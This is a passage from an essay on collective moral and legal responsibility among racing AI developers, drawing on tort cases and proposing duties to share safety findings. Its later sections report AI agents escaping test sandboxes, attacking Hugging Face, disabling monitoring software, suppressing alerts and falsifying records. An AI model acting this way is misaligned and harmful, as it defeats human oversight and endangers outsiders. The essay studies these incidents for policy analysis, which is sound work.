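Whether the replacement argument succeeds depends on how likely a firm that leaves is to be replaced and how much more dangerous the newcomer would be. Suppose one of the three racing firms is thinking of leaving but fears that a newcomer with a 6% risk would take its place. The total risk is 11.5% if the firm stays. If it leaves, the risk is 5.9% without a newcomer and about 13.4% with one, if the other two firms race as hard as before. Leaving therefore lowers the expected risk if the chance of replacement is below about 75%. If the newcomer would be no worse than the firm it replaces, staying is never safer than leaving.

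If a much worse developer is likely to take its place, a developer has a serious reason to stay in the race. It could still refuse to take part, whatever the consequences. Glover names this attitude after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a brave person can let lies rule the world, but not with his help. Glover objects that people who follow this principle may keep themselves free of guilt while others suffer the consequences.

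*Overdetermination and Obligation* suggests that an agent's intentions also help determine whether an act is wrong when the act makes no difference by itself but belongs to a group of acts that together do harm. By that standard, a company that would race even without a careless rival cannot justify racing by the danger that one would replace it.

### Replacement as a reason for secrecy

The replacement argument is weaker as a defence of keeping safety findings secret. The chemical weapons scientist can argue that somebody else would do the work, but nobody else can give the warning if only one company knows about the hidden fault. If that company expects its competitors to find the fault within weeks, its silence does less harm, but it would also give up less by disclosing the fault, because secrecy would protect only a few weeks of its lead.

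The company could reply that disclosure would put a more careless developer in front, but that developer would also have received the warning. Suppose the finding allows both competitors in the three-firm example to halve the risk from their models, from 4% to 2% each. The total risk falls from 11.5% to 7.8%, so losing the lead would have to add more than 3.7 percentage points before silence became safer. Silence might be safer if a finding hardly improved safety but revealed how to train much more capable models. The company would have to make this comparison for each finding, and could not justify silence in every case by saying that it is the most careful developer.

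### Pressure as part of a firm's own conduct

Someone who rejects collective responsibility can still hold developers to account for what they do to one another. In Lewis's burglary example, the acquaintance stole nothing, but he is responsible for tempting the thieves. Lewis also discusses a prime minister who takes the blame for his chief of staff. The prime minister is not morally guilty of what the chief of staff did, but he is responsible for any encouragement he gave.

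This suggests a middle position, in which a firm's own conduct includes its foreseeable effect on its rivals. A developer that releases a model earlier than planned, knowing that a competitor will cut its tests to keep up, is responsible for the pressure it adds. The competitor is still fully responsible for cutting the tests, because that is a separate wrong.

A defender of the separate-responsibility view may object that nearly all competition puts pressure on somebody. If a baker lowers his prices and a rival responds by using spoiled flour, we blame the rival. But we would judge the baker differently if he knew that every price cut had this result and that customers were falling ill. He might still be allowed to compete, but he would at least have to warn the customers or find another way to attract them. Leaders of several AI developers have publicly described the pressure of the race,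 so they cannot claim, as an ordinary baker could, that they didn't know about it.

In the three-firm example, the middle position accounts for all the race-induced risk. Each firm adds one percentage point to the risk from each of its two competitors' models, which makes six additions, each caused by one identifiable firm. These six points slightly exceed the 5.6 points that the race adds to the total risk, because the total counts a catastrophe only once even if several models fail.

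This works because every competitor in the example adds the same amount of pressure. Suppose instead that a firm shortens its tests as soon as one competitor is racing, and that a second racing competitor makes no further difference. Each of the three firms still runs a 4% risk. But if one firm stopped pressing the others, those two would still press each other, so their risk would stay the same. No single firm's pressure makes a difference, so if each firm answers only for the difference it makes, none of them answers for the 5.6 points that the pressure from all three adds.

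Uncertainty reduces this problem. A firm can seldom be sure that its pressure on its competitors makes no difference, because one of them may be about to slow down. The firm's own racing could then be all that keeps the other one rushing. An individualist can blame the firm for taking that risk. The problem remains if the firm has good reason to believe that both competitors will race whatever it does.

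### What a collective account adds

Parfit once appealed to what people do together in cases where no single act makes a difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined two men who shoot him at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, explains that Parfit thought it a mistake to consider only the effects of each act. On that view, each gunman acts wrongly because the two shots together kill someone, and each racing firm could act wrongly because the firms' combined pressure is dangerous. Kutz also holds people accountable whether or not they made a difference, but his main principle requires a common project, which the gunmen may have and the developers lack.

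By 1988 Parfit had decided that the mistake was his own. His draft uses a case from Donald Regan in which two people each choose between A and B. The outcome is best if both choose B, second-best if both choose A, and bad if they choose differently. If both choose A, each has done the best he could given what the other did, but together they could have done better. Parfit is willing to say that they acted wrongly together, but he denies that they therefore deserve blame as a pair, because he thinks only individuals make decisions or deserve blame.

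The race Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe is similar in one respect, since each side does best for itself by doing what the other does. Two developers might each have good reason to keep racing while the other races, although they would each be better off if both held back. A collective account can describe what is wrong here even if neither company could improve matters alone. It also draws attention to an option neither company has by itself, which is for both to hold back.

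Parfit thinks that people can often reach the best outcome without a theory of groups. If two people know that one outcome is better for both of them than any other, each can expect the other to aim for it. This fails if a credible joker has told each of them that the other will act differently. An executive who keeps announcing, without good evidence, that competitors will never slow down could have the same effect. On the middle position, the company would have to answer for that too.

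The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a similarly individualist view of Held's bystanders, who cannot decide how to help a man who is trapped and bleeding. It holds that the three are responsible separately, that the group has no further responsibility, and that they lacked one sensible person willing to take charge. This is persuasive when the bystanders only need to apply a tourniquet, but no developer can take charge of its competitors. A developer that wants to end the standoff has to work out what they could all do and then propose it. Thinking about the group helps with that, even if the duty to make the proposal belongs to each company.

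### Responsibility gaps

Isaac Taylor (2024), in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a further reason not to expect too much from collective responsibility. Taylor discusses the fear that AI systems will create responsibility gaps, in which they make high-stakes decisions and nobody is morally responsible for the results. Some philosophers hope that groups can be responsible in these cases even if no individual is. Taylor concludes that existing models of collective responsibility will be of limited use, because either they do not apply or the responsibility they establish does not remove the problems that people often associate with a gap.

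These models of collective responsibility are also somewhat hard to apply to the race, since Isaacs's goal-oriented collectives and Kutz's Complicity Principle both require something joint that the developers lack. But the race does not leave a responsibility gap like the ones Taylor discusses. In a reply to Taylor about autonomous weapons, Nathan Wood (2024) argues that one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them. Someone likewise decides when to release an AI model and how long to test it. If the model later does something nobody could have foreseen, there may be no one responsible for that act, but someone is still responsible for the decision to cut the tests.

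Taylor doubts whether collective responsibility removes the problems caused by a responsibility gap. This doubt is relevant after a catastrophe. The victims' families could blame "the developers", but they would still have to turn to each company, because an unorganised group cannot explain itself or make amends. The doubt has much less bearing on the duty to share findings beforehand. The company that found the hidden fault can warn its competitors now without knowing who would be to blame if their models failed.

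## How courts treat several careless parties and one harm

When several careless parties contribute to one injury, a judge has to decide which of them must pay the victim, and how much. The decision does not settle what the parties morally owe, because judges also have to consider what the victim can prove and whether anyone has the money to pay. But some of the reasons judges give bear directly on whether an AI developer is responsible only for its own models.

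If defendants are jointly and severally liable, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, and that defendant can then try to recover part of it from the others. If they are only severally liable, each owes just its own share. Suppose two companies are equally responsible for $90 million of damage and one is bankrupt. The victim can collect $90 million from the other under the first rule, and $45 million under the second.

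### Two drivers on their way to work

The closest legal parallel to a race between companies is a race between cars, as in *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968). The Delaware Supreme Court describes two teenagers, Robert Race and Ronald Bierczynski, driving to work in separate cars. Cecil Rogers, who was driving the other way with his daughter, testified that the two cars came down a hill almost side by side at 55 or 60 miles an hour, where the limit was 25. Race, who was on the wrong side of the road, swerved back behind Bierczynski. His car then slid sideways for about 300 feet and hit Rogers's, which had stopped. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane and stopped about 35 feet away without hitting anyone.

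A jury found both drivers negligent and found that each driver's negligence had caused the accident. The Supreme Court upheld the judgment against both. Herrmann explains that people who race on a public road act in concert, and that each is liable for the harm another racer does to a third person "because he has induced and encouraged the tort" (a tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue). By contrast, Feinberg's drinkers, who all drove home drunk, did nothing to make one another drive.

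Two drivers can be "acting in concert" without an agreement, although the phrase suggests one. Bierczynski and Race both denied that they had been racing, but Herrmann thought it unimportant whether this was technically a race. He counted it as racing if the two were deliberately competing, or if Bierczynski kept his speed up to stop Race from passing him, and the jury could infer either. Keeping another driver from passing requires no agreement or shared goal. Bierczynski was on his way to work and could have got there without Race. The rule therefore covers a driver who only wants to avoid being overtaken, and a developer that says it has to keep up wants the same thing.

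Other American courts use a similar rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, which Mosk (1980), in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, quotes. One party is liable for another's wrong if it does any of the following:

- It commits a wrong together with the other party, or as part of a common design.
- It knows that the other party is breaching a duty, and gives substantial help or encouragement.
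- It gives substantial help in bringing about a wrongful result, and its own conduct is also a breach of duty to the victim.

A common design can be a tacit understanding, and the other two grounds do not require even that.

The racing rule can matter a great deal when there is little other evidence. In *Wyatt v. Clendaniel*, decided six years after Bierczynski's case, the Delaware Supreme Court saw little independent evidence that a defendant's negligence had caused a death, but still thought there was enough evidence of racing for a jury to consider.

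### Two hunters and one pellet

In *Summers v. Tice* (Carter, 1948), the difficulty was instead that nobody could establish which of two men had shot Charles Summers in the eye. Summers was hunting quail with the two men when a bird flew up between him and them. Both men fired in his direction from 75 yards away, although they could see him. One pellet lodged in his eye and another in his lip.

A victim normally has to show that a particular defendant probably caused the injury. One of two hunters had certainly shot Summers, but each was equally likely to have done it, so under the normal rule he would have lost against both. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not done it. Neither could, so each was liable for all the damage. The court reasoned that both had been negligent towards Summers, and that if one could avoid liability by blaming the other, both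 might avoid it. It left the hunters to divide the cost between themselves.

Carter thought other judges had been "straining" the idea of concert when they applied it to hunters and racing drivers. He preferred to rely on the unfairness of leaving the victim with nothing. That explains his own case but not Bierczynski's, because everyone knew that Race's car had hit Rogers. If careless parties were jointly liable only when no one could tell which of them caused the harm, Race alone would have had to pay. Carter himself quotes an illustration from the Restatement in which two hunters shoot across a public road. One hits an animal and the other hits a traveller. The first hunter is also liable to the traveller, although everyone knows the second hunter shot him.

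### Six makers of blasting caps

In *Hall v. E. I. Du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1972), Judge Weinstein considered eighteen accidents around the United States in which children were injured by blasting caps, the small charges that set off larger explosives. Until 1965 the industry put no warning on individual caps. The children's lawyers could not say which company had made which cap, so they sued the industry's trade association and six manufacturers, which made up almost the whole American industry.

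According to Mosk's summary of the reasoning, there was evidence that the companies, acting independently, had kept to an industry-wide safety standard. They had also left some safety investigation and design, such as labelling, to their association, and had cooperated in making and designing the caps. This evidence supported the conclusion that they jointly controlled the risk. If the children could show that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would have to prove that it had not. The court limited this approach to small industries, because what is fair to five or ten producers might be quite unreasonable for a great many small ones.

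### Paying by market share

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Sindell alleged that the drug had given her a tumour, and that its makers had not tested it properly or warned of the danger. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula. A generation later, Sindell could not say which one had made her mother's supply, so the trial court dismissed her claim.

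Mosk, writing for a majority of the California Supreme Court, found that none of the earlier rules could help her unless it was changed. In the hunting case, everyone who might have fired the shot was in court, but in her case only five of the 200 companies were still in the appeal, so the one that had harmed her might not be among them.

The companies had not acted in concert either. They had relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing, but Mosk regarded this as common industry practice, not an understanding to test badly. If imitation were enough, almost any manufacturer could be liable for the defective products of its whole industry.

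He also gave three reasons for not following the blasting caps case. There were 200 companies instead of six. Sindell had not alleged that the companies delegated safety work to a trade association. And the US Food and Drug Administration had largely determined how the companies tested and labelled their drugs, so it would be unfair to make one company pay for another's product just because it had followed the industry's standards.

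Mosk then extended Carter's rule. If Sindell sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken, each would owe a part of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it had not made the DES her mother took. One company had already got out of the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born. The court decided only that her case could go ahead, not whether her allegations were true.

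Suppose the drug injured 1,000 women, each of whom suffered $1 million of damage, and one company sold 10% of it. That company's product probably injured about 100 of the women, causing about $100 million of damage. If the company pays a tenth of every woman's damages, it also pays $100 million. Mosk could therefore say that each company would pay for roughly the damage from its own DES.

Justice Richardson, who dissented, considered each lawsuit separately, where there is a 90% chance that the company had nothing to do with the woman's injury. He objected that the majority was abandoning the requirement to connect a defendant with the harm, and was making companies pay partly because they were rich. Both judges describe the rule accurately. Over many victims, it makes each company pay, on average, for the harm it caused, so it suits a widely used drug better than a catastrophe that happens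 once.

Mosk's rule lets a victim sue much of an industry at once, but it is still close to the separate-responsibility view. It is meant to make each company pay for the harm caused by its own products when nobody can tell the products apart.

### Paying for a share of the risk

In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide how much an employer owed for exposing a worker to asbestos. Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that appears decades later, and doctors usually cannot tell which period of exposure caused it. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the Lords had already allowed victims to claim from any employer that had wrongfully exposed them and so materially increased their risk.

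Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers, one of them insolvent by the time of the case, and also while self-employed. A majority of the Lords held that Corus, which was responsible for the other employer, owed only a share of the damages proportional to its contribution to the risk. Lord Hoffmann treated the creation of the risk as the damage an employer was liable for, although a worker could claim only if he had developed the disease.

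Under this rule, victims bore the shares of employers that had gone out of business. Within three months Parliament passed the Compensation Act 2006, which made each responsible employer liable for all of the damage in mesothelioma cases but let it recover part of that from the others. The Act left the Lords' rule in place for other diseases that raise the same problem of proof. Parliament could accept that Corus had created only part of the risk and still disagree with the Lords about whether the victim or the remaining employers should bear the cost when one employer could not pay. A similar choice would arise if several developers harmed the public and one of them went bankrupt.

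### Which link fits the developers

The five cases connect the defendants in different ways, and most of the connections matter only while nobody knows who did the damage:

| Case | What links the defendants | What each may owe | If everyone knows who did the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bierczynski* | Each encouraged the other | The whole | Both are still liable |
| *Summers* | Both were careless, and either could have done it | The whole | Only the one who did it is liable |
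| *Hall* | They jointly controlled safety | The whole, unless it can clear itself | Probably only the maker is liable |
| *Sindell* | They sold the same product, and any could have supplied it | Its share of the market | Only the maker is liable |
| *Barker* | Each added to the risk | Its share of the risk, or the whole for mesothelioma since the Act | Only the employer that caused the disease is liable |

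People will often know whose AI model caused a disaster, and the rules about uncertainty would then not apply to that developer's competitors. OpenAI, for example, identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face as its own. The rules could matter if someone used several companies' models to design a pathogen and then destroyed the records. Each careless developer might have to show that its own model had not given the decisive help. A developer that had taken proper care would not have to show this, because Carter's rule applies only to wrongdoers.

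The developers do not yet have joint control, since no association runs safety for them. A law review article that Mosk discusses goes further and treats an industry's standard as the cause of an injury, because each company that follows the standard helps sustain it. The same argument could be made about the pace of AI releases, but Mosk declined to apply the theory even to drug companies, and a shared pace is much vaguer than a shared decision to leave warnings off blasting caps.

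Contribution to risk seems to fit the developers' situation well, but a court would struggle to divide the risk among them. In the asbestos cases, judges could compare how long and how heavily each employer had exposed the worker, because one employer's asbestos did not make the next employer careless. Racing firms do make one another careless, which is why no obvious way of dividing the risk worked in the three-firm example. Market share would be a worse measure. DES was equally dangerous whoever made it, but a developer with half the customers and thorough tests might create less danger than a small competitor that hardly tests.

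Encouragement fits the AI race best. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane but was still part of the reason that the other driver crashed, and a developer can contribute to a competitor's accident in a similar way. Delaware had no law against racing on public roads, but Herrmann held that it was negligent because a reasonably prudent person would not do it. A developer's lawyers would reply that companies are usually free to compete, so a victim would have to show that the developer's own haste was careless. She would also need evidence that this haste affected the company whose model failed, such as messages showing that its executives cut a test because of the developer's release date. Mosk's refusal to treat imitation as concert suggests that similar behaviour would not be enough.

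Mosk added that the earlier concert-of-action cases involved a few individuals and a single victim, usually over a short time. A race between AI companies lasts for years and could harm millions of people. Mosk also doubted whether one party could be liable for encouraging another to fail to do something. That doubt would apply to skipping a safety test, but not to releasing the untested model.

If a victim overcame these difficulties, she could collect all of her damages from a developer whose own model played no part in the harm. She would not have to prove that the developers together formed an agent or had a common project, the requirements that kept Isaacs's theory and Kutz's Complicity Principle from covering the race. A racing driver is liable because he himself encouraged the other driver. This is the middle position, on which a firm's own conduct includes its foreseeable effect on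 its rivals. But he is liable for the whole harm, not just the difference his encouragement made.

Herrmann's rule applies only to people who take part in a race, so a pedestrian who watched the two cars come down the hill would not have owed Rogers anything under it, even if he could easily have waved a warning. This gives limited support to the premise that those who jointly create a hazard owe more than bystanders do. Herrmann was deciding who should pay for an accident. He did not have to decide how much a racer must sacrifice to prevent one, and Bierczynski could have prevented his part in it just by slowing down.

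### When cooperation on safety creates liability

In the blasting caps case, the manufacturers' joint work on safety was part of the evidence that they jointly controlled the risk. The drug companies had a stronger defense partly because nobody had alleged that they had such an arrangement. An AI developer's lawyers might therefore advise it not to join a body that pools safety findings and sets common tests, even if antitrust law were not a concern.

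The danger to the company is smaller than it first appears. The children complained that the caps carried no warnings, not that the manufacturers had discussed safety. A body that told every developer about the hidden fault and how to repair it would do what the explosives industry failed to do. As Mosk describes it, the ruling only shifted the burden of proving who had made the caps, so a developer that could show its model was not involved would probably escape liability. The developers could reduce the danger further by having the body circulate findings and letting each company choose its own tests, but they would then lose the benefit of a mandatory minimum standard.

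An exchange of findings could also create liability under the second ground in the Restatement, which requires a party to know that the other is breaching a duty. If a developer learned through the exchange that a competitor had skipped an important test, and then brought forward its own release, putting the competitor under more pressure, it could no longer claim that it did not know. The developer could avoid this liability by keeping to its original release date.

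### Suing one company

All five cases concern compensation for people who have already been hurt, and compensation may be impossible after a catastrophe. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $5 trillion of damage, most of the victims' losses will go uncompensated. Making its competitors jointly liable would bring in more money, but that would not help if the catastrophe killed nearly everyone.

A court can sometimes order a company to change its conduct before worse harm occurs. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked for such an order against OpenAI. His office's announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI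 Group PBC as defendants, but no competitor. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants as "Does" so that the state can add parties later.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which in California law is a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. It says OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The office also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while training and experimenting with its models, and that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

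California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, and that no court had yet ruled on the claims.

Bonta's case treats OpenAI's responsibility as separate from its competitors'. He blames the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and rapid development first. His case is simpler because he does not need to prove that any competitor made the company hurry, but an order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI. As in the three-firm example, one firm's care would not reduce the risk from competitors that still race to keep up with it.

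OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. A common problem is a reason to examine the other companies too, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was also looking at Anthropic. But a common problem is a poor defence for any one company, since each hunter in Carter's case was liable even though the other had been just as careless.

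Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the allegation that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing rests on what OpenAI told the attorney general's office. The Associated Press reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, which is very similar to the hidden fault. A company deciding whether to tell its competitors about such a fault may worry that a prosecutor or a victim will quote the warning in court. Keeping quiet is also legally risky, because Bonta complains of OpenAI's "lack of transparency".

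## What a joint duty to pool safety knowledge would require

The third premise of the argument for sharing is that reducing the danger requires pooling safety knowledge. This is truer of some kinds of safety knowledge than others, and sharing some kinds could even speed up the race. A company that decides to warn its competitors therefore still has to choose what to tell them.

### Four kinds of safety knowledge

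The company that found the hidden fault has an incident finding (its model switched off the monitoring software and falsified the record), a test method that exposes the fault, and a protective technique (a change in training that mostly removes it). It probably also knows of some failed attempts, such as a repair that worked for a week before the behaviour came back.

A joint duty most clearly covers findings about incidents. A university laboratory might invent a test or a fix, but usually only the company where an incident happened can report it. The report can be short and need not explain how the company trains its models. Competitors probably face the same danger and may not suspect it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists both incidents and near misses among the things developers could disclose to one another to avoid repeating mistakes.

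The case for sharing test methods is almost as strong. A competitor that hears about the fault may look for it and find nothing, since the model hides what it has done. But a test can lose its value once developers train their models to pass it. The company could reduce this risk by giving the test to an outside evaluator, who would run it on everyone's models.

Protective techniques are a harder case, because they may have taken months of work and can reveal a good deal about how a company trains its models. Many also make a model easier to sell, since customers want an agent that does what they asked. If competitors could devise their own repair within a few weeks of the warning, the company might fairly charge for its version, as the quarry in the earlier example might ask for half the cost of its survey. If they could not, and the fault was serious, the company should hand over the repair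 first and negotiate payment afterwards.

Companies have little reason to publish failed safety fixes, since doing so doesn't help them sell models. Hearing about a failure usually just saves a competitor some wasted effort. But a competitor about to release a model that relies on the same fix urgently needs to know if, for example, it stops working after a week.

### Knowledge of what rivals' models can do

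Developers also know about their own progress, such as what their next model can do and when they plan to release it. Knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous, as it can in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. A company might warn its competitors that its new model could do a month of research unaided, but they could also take the warning as a reason to hurry.

Antitrust lawyers separate the two kinds of information for a different reason. According to an article on Mondaq, exchanges about vulnerabilities, incidents and defences resemble sharing information about cybersecurity threats, which US authorities have long tolerated. Discussions of capabilities, release timing or training investment come closer to matters that competitors are supposed to decide separately.

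Information about safety can also reveal capabilities. If a company reports that its model disabled the monitoring during a ten-hour task, competitors learn that the model can work for ten hours. The public also needs some information about capabilities to judge the danger. A company can mostly address both problems by describing the fault to its competitors without test scores or release dates, and giving the scores to independent evaluators or a government.

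*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of frontier developers. It describes sharing many findings from safety research as often a mutual interest that serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". It makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The claim is believable for incident findings, but a protective technique can be both safety research and sensitive intellectual property, and sharing one might take away half of a company's lead.

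### What a shared finding is worth

Suppose one of the three racing firms in the earlier example makes a finding that cuts a percentage point from the risk of any firm that uses it.

| What happens to the finding | Risk from each firm's models | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | 4%, 4%, 4% | 11.5% |
| One firm keeps it | 3%, 4%, 4% | 10.6% |
| Two firms use it | 3%, 3%, 4% | 9.7% |
| All three use it | 3%, 3%, 3% | 8.7% |

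Sharing the finding with everyone makes it about three times as valuable to the public and requires almost no extra research. Sharing it with one competitor achieves about two-thirds of the possible reduction, so an exchange is worth having even if some developers stay out.

These figures assume that the firms keep the extra safety. A firm might instead reason that it can now release its model a month earlier and be no more dangerous than before. If all three give up the whole percentage point this way, each firm's risk returns to 4% and the total to 11.5%.

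The benefit can vanish even if each firm intends to keep half of it. Suppose each accepts an extra half point of risk to move faster, and its haste adds a quarter of a point to the risk from each of its two competitors. Each firm's risk then rises from 3% back to its original 4%, with half a point coming from its own choice and half a point from its competitors' haste. If each firm's haste instead added half a point to the risk from each competitor, every firm would be at 4.5% and the total risk would be 12.9%, higher than before the finding.

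Secrecy doesn't avoid this problem, because a firm can also use a secret finding to move faster. With the smaller pressure effect, a firm that keeps the finding secret and uses half of the safety gain for speed runs a 3.5% risk, while its competitors, who have to keep up without the finding, run 4.25% each. The combined risk is again 11.5%. The problem comes from converting safety into speed, whoever has the finding, so an exchange could require its members not to shorten their planned tests after adopting a shared technique.

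Warnings are less likely than techniques to have this effect. A technique makes a developer more confident in its model, whereas news of a hidden fault makes it less confident and gives it more work to do before release. This is another reason to start with incident findings.

### Pooling or slowing down

If the developers' racing is itself wrong, slowing down may be their main duty. If the firms in the example stopped hurrying one another, the total risk would fall from 11.5% to 5.9%, twice the reduction from sharing the finding. Similarly, two drivers racing on a public road may help each other by shouting warnings about potholes, but their main duty to other people is to stop racing.

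Bengio and colleagues supply some evidence for this view, writing that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods" and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If developers already know how to prevent these failures but do not take the time, pooling more knowledge will not give them the time. Pooling could also become a substitute for slowing down. A company that publishes a careful incident report every month may persuade its staff and regulators that it has done its part while releasing models as fast as ever.

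However, slowing down does not fix a fault that nobody has noticed. Three firms that had stopped racing would still each run a 2% risk, and if they did not share their findings, each might spend the extra time making the same discovery. If they also shared the finding, each could cut its risk to 1%, for a combined risk of about 3%.

Sharing is also easier to begin than a joint slowdown. A company can warn others about a hidden fault today without anyone's consent, whereas a slowdown requires an agreement and a way to check that everyone is keeping to it. Lawfare quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It could be years before someone builds the reliable means of verification that this offer depends on.

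Sharing safety knowledge and agreeing to slow down can support each other. Felstead's possible collaborations include an agreement to pause development when a model crosses certain safety thresholds. Such an agreement would hardly work unless developers told one another when a model had crossed one. Shared incident reports could also give competitors the same evidence of danger at the same time, which might make it easier for them to agree to slow down.

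So the third premise is true if it means only that developers need each other's findings about faults they could not quickly discover themselves. Pooling those findings would not be enough, and sharing its reports does not give a company the right to race. A company that decides it cannot slow down, perhaps because a less careful developer would overtake it, has more reason to share, since it has chosen to leave more of the danger in place.

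### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models repeatedly got out of their developers' closed test environments. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed containment failures, and some of the models reached live systems. The sequence of disclosures gives a rough idea of what a duty to pool findings would have required.

In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 23 September. The duty to warn would have begun when OpenAI discovered the access, which may have been some time after June. OpenAI should then have told the Australian government immediately, and told other developers that an agent had entered a government system. It could have warned the developers without naming the site or describing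 the method.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates on which details of the attack on Hugging Face became public. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that one of its agents had escaped from a test using two of its models, one an unreleased prototype, and that the company had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for it. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

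OpenAI met much of the duty with its announcement, in which it told every developer what had happened and admitted an embarrassing choice. The duty would also have required OpenAI to explain the escape privately to developers running similar tests, and to contact anyone else the agent might have reached. An exchange would also have let Hugging Face ask all the developers at once, on 16 July, to check whether the intruder was one of theirs, instead of waiting to find out.

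On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Lau and colleagues report that a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. As soon as Anthropic understood this, the duty would have required it to tell other developers to check their own test environments and to alert anyone who used the same partner. Neither message would have revealed anything about how Anthropic trains Claude.

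More cases followed in September. On the 20th an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Other developers may rely on similar switches, so they needed to hear about the failure within hours, even if a full explanation took weeks. A few days after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving US federal agencies. Fladgate does not date the Google and Meta cases, but the same duty to share what it knew would have applied to each company from the day it discovered its own failure.

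After OpenAI's October disclosure about agents that could disable its monitoring, competitors would have needed a test for the behaviour as well as a warning.

We can only guess whether earlier sharing would have prevented any of the later incidents. A report about the Medicare portal might have led Anthropic to check its test environments sooner. But the incidents had different causes, and an agent could still have broken out of a sandbox that its developer had just confirmed was sealed off from the internet. OpenAI chose to leave safeguards off in the Hugging Face test, so it would have learned nothing new from a competitor's finding. If it already knew about the Medicare access by then, knowing did not prevent the next incident. Sharing news of the failed kill switch seems more likely to have helped, because a developer that heard about it could have tested its own switch the same day.

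The record therefore supports fast warnings, but it is only modest evidence that missing knowledge caused the incidents. It fits Bengio and colleagues' judgement that developers often failed to use precautions they already had. A warning can still help in such cases by showing a developer that neglecting a particular precaution has just caused trouble elsewhere.

A workable duty must cover only some of what companies learn. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents acted outside bounds that independent evaluators considered acceptable. A competitor that received all of them would probably miss the important ones. Companies might begin by sharing incidents in which an agent affected outsiders or got past a safeguard that other developers also use.

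### What the developers have agreed to

Developers had some arrangements for sharing safety knowledge before these incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but the International Center for Law & Economics points out that the tests covered only models already on the market. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on a prototype, which such tests would have missed.

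On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared the effort to cooperation between airlines and, according to NDTV Profit, said it is "better to try to work together to prioritize safety". *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the same day that the companies were working on a common standards body, modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves.

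Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). According to 李's Chinese-language account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself.

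Held thought a random collection could be responsible for failing to turn itself into a group that can decide. If SAFA opens with these powers, the developers that join will have done much of what is needed to become such a group. The incident rules matter most for pooling safety knowledge. They could require members to tell one another about failures, or only to publish a yearly summary, which would have been little use in July.

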